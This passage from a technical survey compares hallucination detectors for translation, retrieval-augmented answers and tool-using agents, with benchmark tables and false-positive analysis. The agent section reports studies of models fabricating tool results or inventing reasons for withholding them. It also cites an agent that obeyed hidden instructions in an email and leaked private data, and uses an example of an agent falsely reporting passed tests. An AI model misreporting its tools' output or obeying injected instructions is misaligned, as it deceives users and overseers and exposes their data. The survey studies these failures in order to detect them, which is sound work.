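| Llama-3-8B | 0.734 | 0.610 | 0.752 |

The memory score added only 0.01 to 0.02 to the context score. In the chunk version, it added 0.04 to 0.10.

ReDeEP also needs labeled examples to choose its heads, layers and weights, and the best choice varies widely between benchmarks. For Llama-3-8B, the token-level version used 3 heads and 30 of 32 layers on RAGTruth, but 1 head and 1 layer on Dolly. The selection should be more stable if the scores isolated fixed mechanisms for reading and remembering.

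### LUMINA

Yeh and colleagues wanted to avoid this selection. Their context score replaces the retrieved passages with unrelated ones and measures how far the prediction of each token changes. This is close to the removal test, except that the prompt still contains passages. Instead of comparing probabilities token by token, LUMINA compares the meanings of the likely tokens. With the standard settings, its formula reduces to

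context score = ½ · ‖m − m′‖²,

where m is the average of the vocabulary tokens' vectors, scaled to length 1 and weighted by their probabilities with the real passages. The average m′ is the same with the unrelated passages. If the swap only changes the prediction from "big" to "large", the score stays low because the two vectors are similar.

The memory score measures how late in the network the model settles on its prediction. LUMINA applies the logit lens after each layer l and computes

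memory score = Σ_l l · (1 − min(p_l / p, 1)) / Σ_l (l / H_l),

where p is the final probability of the model's top choice and p_l is its probability after layer l. H_l is the entropy, i.e. the uncertainty, of the layer's prediction. Suppose p is 0.8 and there are three intermediate layers. If the top choice has probabilities of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 in these layers, the numerator is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. If it has 0, 0 and 0.2, the numerator is 1 + 2 + 2.25 = 5.25. Confident intermediate layers increase the denominator and so lower the score. LUMINA reduces the score further if the model did not write its top choice, then subtracts the context score with equal weight and averages over the answer.

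A late decision could have causes other than memory, such as a difficult inference from the passages. To check the scores, Yeh and colleagues tested four predictions, including that passages should raise the context score and lower the memory score. All four held in four models, with p-values below 0.001. But the tests covered more than 65,000 tokens, enough to make even small differences statistically significant, and an answer is also harder to predict without passages. The remaining errors often involved tasks that required more reasoning, which is consistent with difficult inferences also causing late decisions.

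The next table compares LUMINA on RAGTruth with ReDeEP, the model's average uncertainty about its tokens, and SAPLMA, a classifier trained on hidden states.

| AUC | Uncertainty | SAPLMA | ReDeEP | LUMINA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.696 | 0.651 | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.768 | 0.834 | 0.806 | 0.857 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.707 | not tested | 0.750 | 0.745 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.761 | 0.807 | 0.762 | 0.769 |

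On HalluRAG, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia articles, LUMINA scored 0.915 to 0.990, compared with 0.677 to 0.787 for ReDeEP. These scores are uncertain because the reported precision and recall imply only 79 answers per model, 10 to 20 of them hallucinated.

LUMINA also worked when a different model processed the answers. Averaging is again a weakness, since 64% of a sample of missed hallucinations were in summaries otherwise based mostly on the source.

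### Reading GPT-4.1-mini's answers with a small model

Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, trained several classifiers on the scores from ReDeEP's chunk version. They computed the scores with a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on questions about the financial reports of large US companies. The model has 28 layers with 16 heads each, which gives 448 context scores and 28 memory scores for every sentence. They removed redundant scores, which left 341 for the classifiers.

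The labels came from other models. A verifier called LettuceDetect marked unsupported text, and two language models checked the answers. Tan and colleagues kept an answer if at least one of the two agreed with LettuceDetect, which left 1,852 of 3,000 answers. This filter removes questionable labels, but it probably also removes many of the difficult cases.

They then applied the classifier to new answers by Qwen3-0.6B and, without retraining, to answers by GPT-4.1-mini. An answer counted as flagged if the classifier flagged any of its sentences.

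| F1 (%) | Answers by Qwen3-0.6B | Answers by GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge | 84.4 | 76.9 |
| RAGAS, a verifier using GPT-4.1 | 77.7 | 76.2 |
| InterpDetect | 74.7 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 80.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B as judge | 31.5 | 44.8 |

On GPT-4.1-mini's answers, InterpDetect nearly matched GPT-5's F1, but with more false alarms and fewer misses. InterpDetect found 94% of the hallucinated answers with a precision of 63%, while GPT-5 found 66% with a precision of 92%. Flagging many answers also tends to inflate F1. If half the answers are hallucinated, flagging every answer gives an F1 of 67%.

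The small model's scores were clearly more useful than the judgments it gave when prompted. But they are only indirect evidence of how GPT-4.1-mini used the passages. Tan and colleagues also found no link between context scores and copying heads in Qwen3-0.6B, so that part of ReDeEP's explanation may not hold for all models.

### How much comes from the contribution signal?

LUMINA provides the cleanest evidence because it requires no training on labeled answers. On RAGTruth, its AUC was 0.01 to 0.09 higher than that of plain uncertainty. The contribution signal therefore improves detection, but the model's confidence alone achieves much of the performance.

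In Yeh and colleagues' comparison, ReDeEP's AUC advantage over confidence with Llama-2-13B was only about 0.04. Sun and colleagues had earlier reported a larger gap, with an AUC of 0.591 for uncertainty, about 0.23 below ReDeEP. But their uncertainty results for Llama-2-13B are identical to those for Llama-2-7B on every metric, which suggests a copying error.

Plain hidden-state probes perform nearly as well as ReDeEP without calculating contributions. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* compares the methods on RAGTruth and two other question-answering benchmarks. The table gives the average AUC.

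| Detector | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.762 | 0.744 | 0.776 |
| ReDeEP | 0.791 | 0.765 | 0.816 |
| TSV, which learns to shift the hidden states | 0.824 | 0.770 | 0.842 |
| Verifier that checks names and numbers | 0.847 | 0.796 | 0.876 |

ReDeEP was 0.02 to 0.04 better than the linear probe, but TSV and the paper's own verifier were better still. Features that separate context from memory are therefore a reasonable choice, but a classifier can learn equally useful ones from the hidden states.

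The contribution signal is harder to isolate in InterpDetect. Its context scores compare the meaning of each answer sentence with that of a source sentence selected by attention, so the classifier may work largely as a verifier. A control that used the most similar source sentence instead would show what the model's internals add.

The same question arises for a newer method. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) use relevance propagation to estimate how much each fragment of an answer depends on the passages and on earlier fragments. In their example, a hallucinated fragment depended more on the earlier answer and less on the passages, as the original hypothesis from translation predicts. They then pass each fragment and its main sources to AlignScore, a verifier they fine-tuned for this task.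 They report better overall results than earlier detectors on RAGTruth and Dolly, but AlignScore can detect unsupported text without any relevance scores.

### A direct test of reading and remembering

None of these benchmarks records whether an answer came from the passages or from memory. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) introduces AttriWiki, a dataset that does.

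They started with names in Wikipedia passages and asked a model for each name without showing it the passage, such as who was king of England during the Battle of Evesham. If the model got the name right in any of three tests, they deleted it from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If the model failed all three, they left the name in, so the model had to read it. They then added an unfinished sentence to be completed with the name. This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

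Their main probe is a linear classifier. It forms a weighted average of the hidden states from all layers,

h̄ = Σ_l a_l · h_l,

and computes the probability of recall as σ(w · h̄ + b), where the weights a, w and b come from training and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the last token of the name, the probe reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.94 to 0.96. At the first token the model generated, it reached 0.91 to 0.92. A slightly larger neural network gave the best result, 0.961.

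The dataset leaves room for shortcuts, since the recalled names are all ones that the model knows, and these tend to be more famous. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages reached about 0.66, so wording and topic reveal part of the answer. The name also appears in the prompt only when the model has to read it, so a probe could simply detect repetition. Brink and colleagues tested these possibilities with questions from SQuAD, a collection of questions about given passages:

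- When they paired a fact the model knew with an irrelevant passage, the probe attributed 92% of answers to memory. It was therefore not just detecting the presence of a passage.
- When the passage and memory both contained the answer, it attributed 87% to the passage. It was therefore not just detecting whether the model knew the fact. But nobody knows which source the model used in these cases, so this figure is not an accuracy.
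- When an unrelated passage happened to contain the answer, the linear probe's accuracy fell to 0.72 and the neural network's to 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5.

The last result suggests that repetition accounts for part of the linear probe's performance and most of the neural network's.

On new datasets, the linear probe was right in 92% to nearly 100% of cases, but each dataset contained only one kind of answer. The SQuAD questions had passages and required reading, while the questions in the other set had no passages and required recall.

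Conflicts between a passage and memory were harder. Brink and colleagues gave the models a false statement that contradicted a fact in their memory, then asked about that fact. The probe had to predict whether the model would repeat the false statement or answer from memory. It scored 0.77 to 0.81, although its training data contained no such conflicts. An earlier probe trained on conflicts scored 0.64 to 0.76. Scores varied widely by subject, and the new probe scored only 0.37 with Mistral-7B on facts about companies and their products. Each model also needs its own probe.

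### The right source and the wrong answer

Knowing where an answer came from is not enough to detect unsupported text, because models can misreport passages. Brink and colleagues compared the probe's predictions with whether the answers were right. When the model had the answer in memory and the passage was irrelevant, relying on the passage raised the risk of error by up to about 70%. When only the passage contained the answer, relying on memory raised the risk by about 30%.

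The second case is the usual one in retrieval, and the increase is small. Answers from the right passage were still wrong about three quarters as often as answers from memory. Automatic grading probably exaggerates this, because it can reject correct answers that are worded differently, such as "smaller" instead of "smaller houses". Even so, source contribution is only weak evidence of a correct answer in this case.

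Sun and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In hallucinated answers by Llama-2-7B, they located the part of the context that received the most attention while the model wrote the unsupported words. GPT-4o classified it as the relevant part in 77.5% of cases, close to the share of unfaithful clinical summary sentences with correctly placed attention. In those cases, the model had apparently attended to the right information but lost or changed it in later processing.

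### Training the model to flag its own hallucinations

A detector can also skip the question of origin and learn directly from examples of unsupported text. Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, attach a small classifier, called a *detection head*, to a middle layer of a language model. For each token, the head estimates the probability that it is hallucinated. Unlike an ordinary probe, it trains together with the model, using the combined loss

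L = L(next token) + λ · L(hallucination),

so the hidden states themselves change to make hallucinations easier to detect.

The training data, RAGognize, uses facts that appeared in Wikipedia with references dated after May 23, 2024, too late for the four models that wrote the answers to have learned them. The models could almost never answer correctly from memory, which removes the ambiguity but also makes the data unlike ordinary use. Half of the prompts include passages that contain the answer, and the model should decline to answer the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the tokens in 18,492 answers.

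Training with the head also changed what the models wrote. Llama-2-7B's share of hallucinated answers fell from 57% to 13%. Training only on correct answers reduced the share to 44%, but made hallucinations more common when the passages did contain the answer.

Ridder and colleagues then compared detectors on several datasets. An asterisk marks results on a dataset that the detector had trained on.

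| AUC for single tokens | RAGTruth questions | RAGognize | HDM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGognizer | 0.903 | 0.933* | 0.770 |
| HallucinationProbes, a hidden-state probe | 0.701 | 0.700 | 0.764 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.854* | 0.778* | not tested |
| LettuceDetect | 0.956* | 0.610 | 0.690 |
| Perplexity | 0.646 | 0.584 | 0.596 |

LettuceDetect scored 0.956 on familiar data but only 0.610 on RAGognize, so a high score on one benchmark may be a poor guide to performance on another. RAGognizer transferred well to RAGTruth but only slightly outperformed the hidden-state probe on HDM-Bench. For whole answers, the probe did better than RAGognizer on two of the three datasets that were new to RAGognizer.

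They also tested conflicts between passages and memory. RAGognizer had an AUC of 0.938 for whole answers when the passage contradicted what the model was likely to know, and 0.961 when the two agreed. Without a passage, its AUC fell to 0.693. The verifier MiniCheck had a similar pattern (0.954, 0.981 and 0.685). Agreement should be the hardest case for a detector that tries to tell where an answer came from, because the answer could have come from either the passage or memory. But RAGognizer did slightly better in that case than when the two conflicted. It also read the answers with Qwen3-4B rather than the model that wrote them. It therefore probably works much like a verifier, by comparing the answer with the passage.

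## Can the measure detect when an agent ignores or invents tool results?

No published study appears to have used ALTI+ or the likelihood gap to flag an agent's false reports about its tools. The closest experiment, which used the attention-based Lookback Lens, suggests that such a detector would find invented additions much more easily than contradictions.

An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop. At each step the model can write a *tool call*, which names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a lookup tool and an order number. Software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context. The model then writes another call or a final report. Researchers call the record of these steps a *trajectory*.

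### Four kinds of failure

Agents can go wrong when they call a tool or when they report its result. What counts as the source differs between the two.

| Failure | Example | Source | Is a low source contribution likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a wrong or nonexistent tool | A customer asks where a parcel is, and the agent calls the refund tool | The request and the list of tools | Perhaps for a nonexistent tool, but a wrong tool from the list may draw heavily on the list |
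| Inventing arguments | The agent looks up an order number that nobody gave it | The request and earlier tool results | Yes, unless the agent copied the number from the wrong record |
| Reporting something the tool did not return | The tool returns no account balance, and the agent reports one | The tool result | Yes for an invention, no for a misreading |
| Leaving out something the tool returned | Three tests failed, and the agent mentions one | The tool result | No, because the rest of the report may draw on the result |

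Source use would be the better measure for omissions, as in translation, but low source use would also flag a lot of ordinary work, because agents normally ignore most of what their tools return. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) counts a line of tool output as used when something from it, such as a number or file path, appears in the agent's later messages, commands or reasoning. By this count, agents used 27% of the tokens their tools returned, and used nothing from 36% of the results.

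### Wrong tool calls

The closest evidence on wrong tools and arguments comes from a classifier that does not measure contribution. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) wanted to catch wrong calls before the agent carries them out. They took conversations about calculations in areas such as health and finance, removed the original tool call and had a model write its own. They labeled the new call as wrong if its tool or arguments differed from the original.

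A small neural network then learned to predict these labels from the model's final-layer hidden states. Its inputs were the states at the start of the tool's name, the average state over the arguments, and the state at the closing bracket.

| Model | Share of calls that were wrong | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24% | 86% | 53% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 71% | 61% | 18% |
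| Qwen-7B | 17% | 34% | 62% | 24% |

The classifier was fairly reliable for GPT-OSS-20B, but about two thirds of its flags for Qwen-7B were false alarms. The results may also be too favorable, because for two of the models they cover all 2,411 calls in the dataset, apparently including the 60% meant for training.

A simpler check is to have the model write the tool call three times and look for disagreement. Healy and colleagues report that this found 79% of the wrong calls for GPT-OSS-20B, 73% for Llama and about 45% for Qwen, with almost no false alarms. It needs several runs, whereas the classifier reuses values from the original run.

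The classifier could be detecting wrong calls from many signals in the hidden states, such as the model's uncertainty. Its success therefore doesn't show that the request or the list of tools contributed less to wrong calls than to correct ones.

### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

A verifier can also read the whole trajectory and look for the mistake. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well 13 language models do this. The benchmark has 693 trajectories from seven agent systems, averaging 7.6 steps, and 443 of them end in a wrong answer. Annotators marked the step that caused each wrong answer and assigned it to one of five categories: planning, retrieval, reasoning, human interaction or tool use.

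| Share of faulty steps found | All categories | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 41.1% | 14.6% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 33.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5 | 32.7% | 4.9% |
| Average of five proprietary models | 35.7% | 11.6% |
| Average of eight open models | 10.9% | 6.3% |
| Random choice | 8.7% | 7.2% |

Tool-use errors were by far the hardest for the proprietary models. This category covers missing or unnecessary calls, wrong arguments and conflicting parallel calls, but not misreported results.

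Liu and colleagues deliberately made the benchmark difficult by removing every trajectory on which four language models had agreed about the label and the faulty step. Those four were among the 13 models they then tested. All 13 date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models would probably do better.

For three of the models, average accuracy fell from 29.9% on trajectories of up to five steps to 11.4% on those with eleven or more. Showing the trajectory one step at a time raised average accuracy from 24.3% to 36.6%, but used almost three times as many tokens. A contribution measure could help if it pointed the verifier to the right step, but AgentHallu does not test one.

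### Answers that misreport a correct result

*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) examines what models write after a correct tool call. Its benchmark contains omissions and three kinds of unsupported text: contradictions of the tool result, additions to it, and claims to abilities that no available tool provides, such as an offer to book a table.

Most of the errors are artificial. Ivanov and colleagues usually created a contradiction by changing the tool result and leaving the answer as it was. In one example, the answer gives a color's red value as 184, but the altered tool result gives 95.

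Lookback Lens compares attention to the context with attention to the text already generated. The version tested was trained on news summaries. The table gives F1 for whole answers. The last row shows the F1 a detector would get by flagging every answer, calculated from the number of answers of each kind.

| F1 (%) | Contradictions | Additions | Claimed abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 11.0 | 58.1 | 56.9 |
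| GPT-4o as judge | 55.2 | 68.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, fine-tuned on ToolHACE | 92.8 | 96.4 | 94.8 |
| Flagging every answer | 31.3 | 46.9 | 36.7 |

Lookback Lens detected additions and claimed abilities moderately well. It scored only 11.0 on contradictions, so it must have missed more than two thirds of them. The hypothesis predicts this, since a model can attend closely to the red value in a tool result whether or not it reports that value correctly.

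But the evidence is indirect, because Lookback Lens is a trained classifier, not a plain measure of contribution. It had already transferred poorly between summaries and answers, so the change of task may explain part of the failure. Training on tool results might fix that part.

Lookback Lens scores the words in an answer, so it cannot flag an omission. Yet omissions were the most common fault in 2,155 unedited faulty answers from small models, at 32.7% compared with 14.2% for contradictions.

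### Withholding or damaging a tool result

Other experiments change what a tool returns, let the agent continue, and measure how its behavior changes. The likelihood gap instead scores text that has already been written.

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave three agents 43 tasks that required checking certain facts before a single action, such as a refund. Withholding one decisive record made the agents 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act, but they still acted in 47% to 54% of cases. In 22 tasks, the researchers instead changed the record to rule out the action, which made the agents 55 to 70 points less likely to act.

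The record therefore mattered on average, but the agent would often have acted without it. This creates the same problem as an answer from memory. If the record is present and permits the refund, the refund is supported, but a removal test would probably assign the record a low contribution. Lin and colleagues say their tests cover observable support, not what the model relied on internally.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, made the result unusable. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional account. The model either gave an unsupported value or invented a reason for withholding it in 14.1% of 688 cases. How the tool failed made a large difference:

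| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| An error message or a timeout | 0% |
| A success message with a cut-off result | 3.5% |
| A success message with an empty result | 8.1% |
| A success message with a corrupted value | 23.3% |
| A success message with a redacted value | 45.3% |

Sethi and colleagues count two behaviors as fabrication that a contribution measure should score very differently. If the tool returns the corrupted value "#Zx!!" and the model reports a balance of $4,182.30, the number cannot have come from the tool result, so the source contribution should be low. If the model reports a balance of "#Zx!!", it has copied the tool result, so the source contribution should be high. The published rates do not separate the two behaviors.

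Simpler checks may be enough for such failures. When Sethi and colleagues required the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded before answering, dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. The required statement also served as a detector, since more than 99% of responses that declared a failure were honest. If the tool returned nothing, the logs can confirm that a result was invented. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) flags any answer that attributes a result to a tool when the logs contain no tool output.

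### The likelihood gap for single tool results

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, compute a likelihood gap for tool results and use it to decide which tools an agent should keep. A tool's score is the leave-one-out drop in likelihood, calculated by removing the tool's output instead of a retrieved passage.

In one task, the agent needs a price, an exchange rate and a calculator to work out by how much a payment exceeds a deposit. The published scores for four requests show why this is not yet an error detector:

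| Answer | Correct? | Price | Exchange rate | Calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.86 | Yes | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 49.26 | No | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 22.52 | No | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| 280.21 − 280.00 = 0.21 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A detector that flagged scores below 1 would flag only the last answer, which is correct. That answer's scores are probably low because it includes the subtraction. Once the model has written "280.21 − 280.00 =", it can complete the answer without the tool results. The two wrong answers depend strongly on all three tool results, so the model seems to have used the right information but made a mistake with it.

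The pattern also appeared in a larger sample. Zhang and colleagues ranked the tools separately for correct and wrong answers, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, trace an agent's action back through its history. They reveal the history to the model one step at a time and measure how much each step raises the probability of the action:

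gain_i = log P(action | steps 1 to i) − log P(action | steps 1 to i−1).

They then remove single sentences from the most influential steps. Three of their eight trajectories bear directly on the hypothesis:

- An agent failed to find a report, claimed to have found other sources and wrote a training manual anyway. The user's request contributed most to the manual, and the search results contributed less. Here the hypothesis holds.
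- An agent wrongly answered "Belarus" to a question about a library catalog. The largest contribution came from a search result that mentioned Belarus but did not answer the question.
- An agent read an email containing hidden instructions and sent private data to a stranger. The email contributed most, so the agent relied on the tool result far too much.

The researchers chose or built these cases to illustrate the method, so the cases cannot show how often each pattern occurs.

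### An example with a test log

Suppose a user asks an agent to run a program's tests and report the results without fixing any failures. The log lists three failed tests. The table gives hypothetical mean log-probabilities for sentences the agent might write, with and without the log in its history.

| Sentence | Situation | With the log | Without the log | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Three tests failed." | Correct | −0.3 | −2.4 | 2.1 |
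| "All tests passed." | Contradicts the log | −2.9 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| "All tests passed." | The run crashed and the log is empty | −0.7 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| "Two tests failed." | Misreads the log | −1.6 | −2.5 | 0.9 |
| "Three tests failed." | Correct, and the agent noted the number earlier | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| "I have not tried to fix anything, as you asked." | Correct, based on the request | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |

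A detector that flags gaps below 0.5 catches both false claims that all tests passed. It misses the misread number, because the log makes any sentence about failed tests more likely. It also wrongly flags the last two sentences.

The agent's own notes cause one of these false alarms because they belong to the target prefix and still contain the number after the log is removed. Results from later tools can have the same effect, much like duplicated passages in retrieval. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a calculator processed readings from a sensor. The sensor's score was 0.55 when they deleted only its output, but 1.86 when they also reran the later tools without it.

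Removing the notes together with the log would avoid this, but notes contain more than copied results. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), removing all of an agent's earlier reasoning significantly changed its next action in 37.9% of turns on one benchmark. Removing only the parts that a language model had marked as wasteful did so in 10.5%. If the notes were removed too, the gap would therefore measure much more than the influence of the log.

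Qian and colleagues' step-by-step method handles notes better because it credits the log when it first appears, before the agent has written anything about it. But the credit then depends on the order of the steps. If the user has already mentioned three failures, a log that confirms them receives little credit.

The other false alarm occurs when a sentence rests on the request instead of the log, which is common in agent work. In another of Qian and colleagues' cases, an agent correctly answered two questions about an attached memo, but the user's request still contributed more than the memo. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark of 1,351 trajectories, the main source of an agent's behavior can be an instruction, a tool result, a stored memory or a configuration setting. A low contribution from the log should count against a sentence only if the sentence should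 rest on the log, and deciding that requires much of the work that a verifier does.

The calculation also takes a lot of compute when the history is long. Suppose the history has 100,000 tokens and 50 tool results. Scoring it once in full and once without each result takes 51 runs, or about 5 million tokens. Reusing the computation up to each removed result would save roughly half if the results were evenly spread.

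Zhang and colleagues found that scoring 400 requests took about 3 minutes with 15 tools and more than 2 hours with 120. Scoring took 46 times as long with eight times as many tools because there were more results to remove and each run had to process a longer context.

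## How often do these detectors flag correct text?

Published false-positive rates range from about 2% to well over 50%, depending on the detector, the kind of error and the threshold. When unsupported text is rare, even a 2% rate can produce many times more false alarms than correct flags. This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because researchers fill them with errors to have enough to study.

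### How rarity lowers precision

ALTI+ had a precision of 67.4% when Dale and colleagues set its threshold to find 90% of the fully detached hallucinations in the German–English corpus. Onyshchuk and colleagues count 129 such cases among about 3,415 translations. ALTI+ therefore finds about 116 of them and also flags about 56 of the other 3,286 translations, a false-positive rate of about 1.7%. (With the 118 cases that Guerreiro and colleagues counted, the rate is 1.6%.)

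Now suppose that only one translation in 1,000 is fully detached. Among 100,000 translations, ALTI+ would find 90 of the 100 hallucinations and flag about 1,710 others, so only 5% of its flags would be correct. In general,

precision = r·p / ( r·p + f·(1 − p) ),

where r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and p is the share of hallucinations. The table applies this formula to ALTI+ and to sequence log-probability, whose false-positive rate at the same recall is about 7.9%.

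| Share of fully detached translations | Precision of ALTI+ | Precision of log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 56% |
| 3.8% (the corpus) | 67% | 31% |
| 1% | 35% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.025% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

Both ends of this range occur in practice. The M2M-100 translation models hallucinated in more than 10% of translations for low-resource language pairs, but in at most 0.025% for high-resource pairs. A detector that is useful for the low-resource pairs could therefore be nearly useless for the high-resource ones.

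The calculation assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same on ordinary text, which is probably too pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues chose most of the corpus because some detector had found it suspicious, so ordinary translations may cause fewer false alarms. The calculation also counts any flagged translation that is not fully detached as a false positive, even if it is a severe partial hallucination. Dale and colleagues found mostly hallucinations and other translation errors in the tenth of the corpus with the lowest source contribution. The threshold for 90% recall flags only about 5% of the corpus, so few of the 56 false positives may be correct translations.

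Still, if one translation in 1,000 is fully detached from its source, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.09%, about a nineteenth of the rate in the corpus, for half of the flags to be correct.

### A test on ordinary news

To test their contribution classifier on text not selected for errors, Xu and colleagues translated 10,000 random English news sentences into Chinese and checked the 20 translations that each detector ranked as most suspicious. Nine of the classifier's 20 were hallucinations (45%), as were nine of the fine-tuned XLM-R model's and seven of LASER's. A random selection contained none.

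The classifier's 11 false alarms amount to about 0.1% of the news translations, close to the rate needed above, but that was with a very strict threshold. On the English–Chinese test set, where 27% of the translations were hallucinations, the published precision and recall imply that the classifier flagged about 5% of the others. At that rate, it would raise more than 450 false alarms in the news sample.

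Xu and colleagues then set each detector to flag 1% of the news translations, or 100, and kept only those that both detectors in a pair had flagged. The classifier and LASER both flagged 9 translations, of which one was a false alarm (89% precision). The classifier and XLM-R both flagged 12, of which two were false alarms (83% precision).

That is about what chance would produce if the detectors' mistakes were unrelated, since two lists of 100 drawn at random from 10,000 translations share one item on average. Real hallucinations tend to be on both lists. But with so few flags, changing one label would shift the precision by about 10 percentage points.

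Requiring agreement also means missing more hallucinations. When LASER had to agree with the classifier, recall fell from 86% to 60% on the English–Chinese test set and from 76% to 46% on the German–English one. Recall on the news sentences is unknown because nobody checked the remaining translations. At least one translation in 1,000 was a hallucination, based on the 10 correct flags shared with XLM-R.

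The news test does not show how often low source contribution alone would flag correct text, because the classifier mainly detects whether the model keeps using the same source tokens.

### Poor, short and informal translations

Many of the classifier's false alarms were bad translations but not hallucinations. On the labeled test sets, its false-positive rate was highest for incomprehensible translations that still followed the source phrase by phrase, and next highest for incomplete ones. These flags are mistakes only if the goal is to find hallucinations rather than bad translations in general.

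Other false alarms concern translations with nothing wrong. In *HalOmi*, Dale and colleagues show some English–Spanish examples:

| English source | Spanish translation | Human judgment | Mean log-probability | Source contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full sentence about the entertainer Larry Grayson | A full sentence | Correct | −0.74 | 0.64 |
| ":::Jeez." | "Dios mío." | Correct | −1.99 | 0.58 |
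| "Kemet." | "Kemet." | Correct | −2.76 | 0.69 |
| "Bye," | "Hasta luego, amigo." | "amigo" is hallucinated | −2.58 | 0.58 |
| ":::Oh" | "¿Por qué no lo haces?" ("Why don't you do it?") | Hallucinated | −2.18 | 0.37 |

Log-probability ranks the correct "Kemet." as more suspicious than both hallucinations. Dale and colleagues point out that the translation is short and consists of a rare word, and that short sentences are unusual in the model's training data. Averaging over tokens makes this worse because one improbable word affects a short translation's score more. A word with a log-probability of −8 adds −0.4 to the average if the translation has 20 tokens, but about −2.7 if it has three.

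Source contribution avoids this mistake, because the model copied the name from the source. However, "Dios mío", a correct translation of "Jeez", has the same source contribution as the farewell with the invented "amigo", so no threshold on source contribution can flag one without the other. "Jeez" has many possible translations, and Dale and colleagues suggest that this is why detectors flag "Dios mío".

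### Rates for summaries and retrieved answers

Few studies of summaries and retrieved answers report false-positive rates, but these rates can sometimes be calculated from other published figures. *LRP4RAG* (2024), which applies relevance propagation to retrieval-augmented answers, reports a precision of 67.7%, a recall of 74.8% and an accuracy of 68.6% in one of its best settings. These figures imply that about half of the answers were hallucinated and that the detector flagged about 38% of the supported ones.

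In a test on clinical summaries, Yan and colleagues withheld the 20% of HuatuoGPT's sentences with the lowest attention scores. Their results imply that about 18% of the withheld sentences were fully supported, and that the detector therefore flagged about 6% of all fully supported sentences.

For comparison, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for several verifiers on 2,675 RAGTruth answers. *Decision models* choose among fixed verdicts and return a probability for each instead of writing text. Two decision models, Perplexity Decider and jev, had almost the same balanced accuracy as the general language model GPT-6 Sol, about 82.6%, but they made very different errors.

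The last column of the table shows what the precision would be if only 5% of the texts were unsupported.

| Detector | Unsupported texts found | Supported texts flagged | Precision in the test | Precision at 5% unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP4RAG | 75% | 38% | 68% | 9% |
| Attention, HuatuoGPT sentences | 43% | 6% | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94% | 29% | 64% | 15% |
| jev | 79% | 14% | 75% | 22% |
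| Perplexity Decider | 69% | 3% | 92% | 53% |

The rows come from different texts, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But every detector loses much of its precision when unsupported text becomes rare. The attention detector's 82%, for example, depends on a test in which 38% of the sentences were not fully supported.

When a study reports only AUC, estimating the false-positive rate requires assumptions about how the scores are distributed. Bouke reports an AUC of 0.745 for the likelihood gap on RAGTruth sentences. If the scores of supported and unsupported sentences followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that found 90% of the unsupported sentences would also flag about 64% of the supported ones. Raising the threshold until it flagged only 5% of the supported sentences would reduce the share of unsupported sentences found to about 24%.

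Real scores can differ a lot from this pattern. For all hallucinations in the German–English corpus, the same conversion gives ALTI+ a false-positive rate of about 43% at 90% recall, but the measured rate was 66%. F1 can't replace a measured false-positive rate either, because it changes with the share of unsupported texts.

### When the label is wrong

Some flags count as false positives only because an annotator missed an error. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, used a language model to check the labels of 2,675 RAGTruth answers. The model's judgments differed from the original labels in 1,546 cases, and two of the researchers reviewed each of these. They found at least one hallucination in 676 answers where the original annotators had marked none.

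By the original labels, 1,732 of the 2,675 answers were free of hallucinations. If the new labels are right, 39% of those answers were not. A perfect detector would then have a measured false-positive rate of 39% on the original labels. More generally, if a share m of the "supported" labels is wrong, then

measured rate = (1 − m)·f + m·r,

where f is the detector's true false-positive rate and r is the share of the mislabeled texts that it flags.

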